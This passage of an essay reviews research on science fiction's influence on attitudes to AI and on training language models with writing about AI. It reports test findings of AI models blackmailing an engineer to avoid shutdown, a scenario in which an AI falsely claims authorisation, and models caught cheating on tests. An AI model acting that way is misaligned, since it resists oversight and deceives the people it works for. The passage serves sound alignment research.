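The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied fiction's effect on opinion more directly in an experiment published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding to kill, and tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

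Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

Watching science fiction is correlated with opposing the weapons, but this may be because people who already worry about technology choose to watch films about it. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions. But the effect appeared only among the keenest viewers, and researchers who check enough small groups will sometimes find a difference by chance. Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans who opposed the weapons were worried about the weapons themselves.

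The study didn't test caretaker stories, and its result may not carry over to them. A list of film titles is enough to remind people of a killer robot, but the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" look helpful at first, and a reader has to follow Underhill for some time before the free home trial becomes frightening.

### Later studies of audiences

Some surveys have found that people who watch science fiction view new technology more favorably. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reported this for AI in a national US survey. Another survey, of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, measured support for developing technology to upload human minds to a computer. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was about a quarter of a point higher for each step up a four-step scale of how often people watched science fiction.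 The survey did not cover uploading into a world run by an AI like CelestAI, and the link may exist because people who like technology watch more science fiction.

An older study, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, reports results for individual films, including one caretaker story, *WALL-E*. The researchers took a robot that copied people's facial expressions to a Secret Cinema exhibition in London. In their preliminary results, people who had seen more films about robots felt more positive about robots, and *WALL-E*, *Moon* and *Bicentennial Man* contributed to this. But *WALL-E* has a lovable robot hero as well as an autopilot that won't let people go home, and the viewers were probably thinking of the hero.

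*Instant Futures* (2025) also refers to *WALL-E*, in classifying 88 stories that students wrote about futures they didn't want. Its "Wall-E trope" is a dead world without nature, like the Earth the passengers left, rather than the comfortable ship where they forgot how to walk. The researchers chose the label and admit that their labels are somewhat arbitrary, so the label doesn't show what the students remembered of the film.

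*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in general, in which people read or watched a story. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but there was no evidence that they reduced trust in politics. Many popular dystopias have heroes who fight back with some success, but "With Folded Hands" ends with one rebel in hospital and the other pretending to be happy, so its effect might differ.

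*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, concludes that the effects depend heavily on context. This is consistent with the finding that science fiction viewers were warmer towards AI and mind uploading but more hostile to autonomous weapons.

A direct test of caretaker stories would not be difficult. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured people's views on AI before and after they read one of five packets of articles, including one about severe, large-scale dangers from AI. A similar study could give each reader a story without robots, a story about a robot rebellion, or "With Folded Hands", then ask whether a machine should be allowed to overrule people for their own safety. If half the people who read the story without robots said yes, and Williamson's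 story lowered this to 40%, researchers would need nearly 400 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Training models on writing about AI

Researchers can't control everything a person has read, but they can choose all the text used to train a language model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This is small by current standards. Each model learned to predict text from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The four main versions differed only in what that text contained about AI:

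1. One had ordinary web text, with the usual amount of writing about AI.
2. One had the same kind of text with most of the writing about AI filtered out.
3. One had ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs behaving badly, which made up about 1% of the total.
4. One had ordinary text plus a similar amount about AIs behaving well.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from material on AI safety. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers left their situations out of the documents to test whether the effects carried over to new ones.

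The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer. It includes a fifth version, which was given the documents about bad behaviour only in roughly the last tenth of this training. The last column gives results after further training as a chat assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Writing about AI | Main questions | Questions kept back | Main questions, after chat training |
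|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added late | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% only brought the model to about the level of guessing. The rise also disappeared on the held-out questions. Bad examples added late pushed the rate well above 50% on both sets of questions, which is stronger evidence that bad examples can do harm, but good examples had the largest effect.

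Every version had the same chat training, which taught it to follow instructions and prefer better answers. The advantage from good examples lasted through this training. The model trained on bad examples throughout also did better than the ordinary one, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when the bad examples came late, the finished model was worse than the ordinary one. Given these mixed results, it isn't safe to assume that every frightening text about AI makes models more dangerous.

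When Tice and colleagues trained the models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, including the one that had seen good examples. The main results come from one training run for each version and from questions with only two possible answers, which can't show what a model would do in a long task.

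### How much of the effect comes from fiction

Nobody can say how much of this effect comes from fiction, because the filter removed almost every kind of writing about AI. Its list of forbidden terms included 32 names of fictional machines, such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, along with the names of AI companies and safety organisations and technical terms such as "large language model". The filter could also remove a document for combining a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It removed a news report about military ethics and part of a podcast advertising a course on networking. It would probably have removed "With Folded Hands" too, because the story's humanoids call many things dangerous.

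The fall from 45% to 31% could therefore come from stories, news, research papers or all of them together. The invented documents have the same problem, because they included research papers, lectures and news articles as well as science fiction passages and film plots.

Tice and colleagues tested two collections made up only of stories, both about good AIs. The first contained out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a steadfast AI companion. The second contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special marker, and the researchers later told the model to answer as that being. Both collections worked much less well than the documents written for the situations in the test.

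One possible reason is that many of the words in stories describe scenery, plot and other characters. A small model may also struggle to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a decision about its own shutdown. The result is weak evidence that models learn less per word from fiction than from plain descriptions of how AIs behave. We can infer little from it about frightening fiction, since Tice and colleagues didn't test a collection of stories about bad AIs.

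They didn't report a separate test of caretaker stories either. Most of their questions are about things like deception, power and avoiding shutdown, but a few resemble Williamson's story. In one, a medical AI isn't authorised to recommend a treatment it thinks is better than the doctors' plan. The misaligned answer is to pretend to have authorisation, because the patient's welfare comes first. The humanoid who lied about Sledge's brain tumour would have chosen that answer. But the overall rates combine this question with thousands of others, so a model could do well on shutdown and badly on paternalism without the totals showing it.

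### Stories about AIs that behave well

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had more success with fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they tried to correct behaviour seen in tests of the company's Claude 4 models. In invented scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it couldn't serve them if it was decommissioned, so it should threaten to reveal the engineer's affair. Susan Calvin uses a similar argument to explain why Asimov's Machines protect themselves.

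Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the models' safety training hadn't prepared them for such situations, so a model might treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and act like an AI character in one. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They thought this behavior most likely came from science fiction in the training data, but they didn't check this by removing the science fiction. Safety researchers' writing about dangerous AI could have had the same effect.

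As a remedy, the researchers had a language model write better stories, about AIs that follow Anthropic's constitution. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations, and it misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained only on the conversations. The tests involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, none of which the stories had been written to address.

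Kutasov and colleagues then tried about 12,000 stories that describe what an AI thinks and feels as it makes a decision. Many are about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the AI sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm. Adding them to documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. For example, a rate of 30% with the documents alone would fall to between 10% and 23%.

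In the researchers' best result of this kind, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, but the model had been trained on both stories and constitution documents. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour in the tests to about zero. Stories were therefore useful but not the most efficient method. The benefit of training on the constitution documents lasted through later rounds in which the researchers rewarded the model for good behaviour.

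These results seem more favorable to fiction than those of Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the models were more capable or because the stories explained the AI's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. They think the characters' psychological health is important, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

A kind AI can still be overbearing. Training a model on stories in which the AI always knows best and people always thank it could make the model less likely to blackmail people but more likely to overrule them. Anthropic's constitution should discourage such stories, since it tells Claude to respect people's autonomy. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't test caretaker stories separately, and tests for blackmail and sabotage wouldn't show whether a model had become too protective.

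### Decisions from 824 works

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used fiction to test models rather than train them. The researchers asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The list had 824 entries, including films, series, novels and 95 scientific books. The model described the important decisions from memory, turned each one into a question and invented other choices the machine could have made. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers, but people judged only 264 answers, from 51 questions.

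The fictional machines' decisions matched people's judgements 21.2% of the time. A real language model matched people's judgements 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when given a written constitution. Sermanet and colleagues made the constitution from rules that a language model drew from other works in the collection. When they added instructions meant to make the model choose badly, it matched people's judgements 23.3% of the time without a constitution and 92.3% with one.

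The comparison with fiction is limited evidence. Writers usually need a machine to do something wrong, because a robot that always chose well would leave little plot. The real model was only asked which choices were acceptable, and a model can answer such questions well but act differently, as the models that METR caught cheating did.

The test is also small. If the percentages cover all 264 answers, the model with a constitution disagreed with people about 11 times and the model without one about 54 times. Each question has about five answers, so misunderstanding one question could change the score by about two percentage points. The improvement is probably too large to be luck, but the 95.8% figure is only a rough estimate.

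The language model got some plots wrong. In *The Terminator*, the computer Skynet attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat to itself. In the benchmark's question, it plans a nuclear strike to preserve life on the planet, which makes it more like Colossus than a rebellious machine. Sermanet and colleagues argue that an inaccurate plot can still make a good dilemma. That is reasonable for testing a model, but the errors make the 21.2% figure an unreliable measure of how machines behave in science fiction.

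The collection contains at least one caretaker story, *WALL-E*. But the example that Sermanet and colleagues discuss is about the small robot deciding what to do with a green sprout he finds in a boot. People, the robot in the film and the model with a constitution all choose to look after it. A question about whether the autopilot should obey its outdated order would be more relevant. The main scores combine all kinds of fiction, so they don't separately measure how well a model handles decisions like the autopilot's.

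The choice of stories also affects the rules. One rule drawn from Čapek's *R.U.R.* forbids a robot from starting violence "unless in immediate self-defense". Sermanet and colleagues attribute rules like this to science fiction's interest in conflict, and use an automatic process to improve them. A collection made up mostly of stories about killer robots would produce many rules against killing people, but perhaps none against restricting their freedom, as the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" do when they remove doorknobs.
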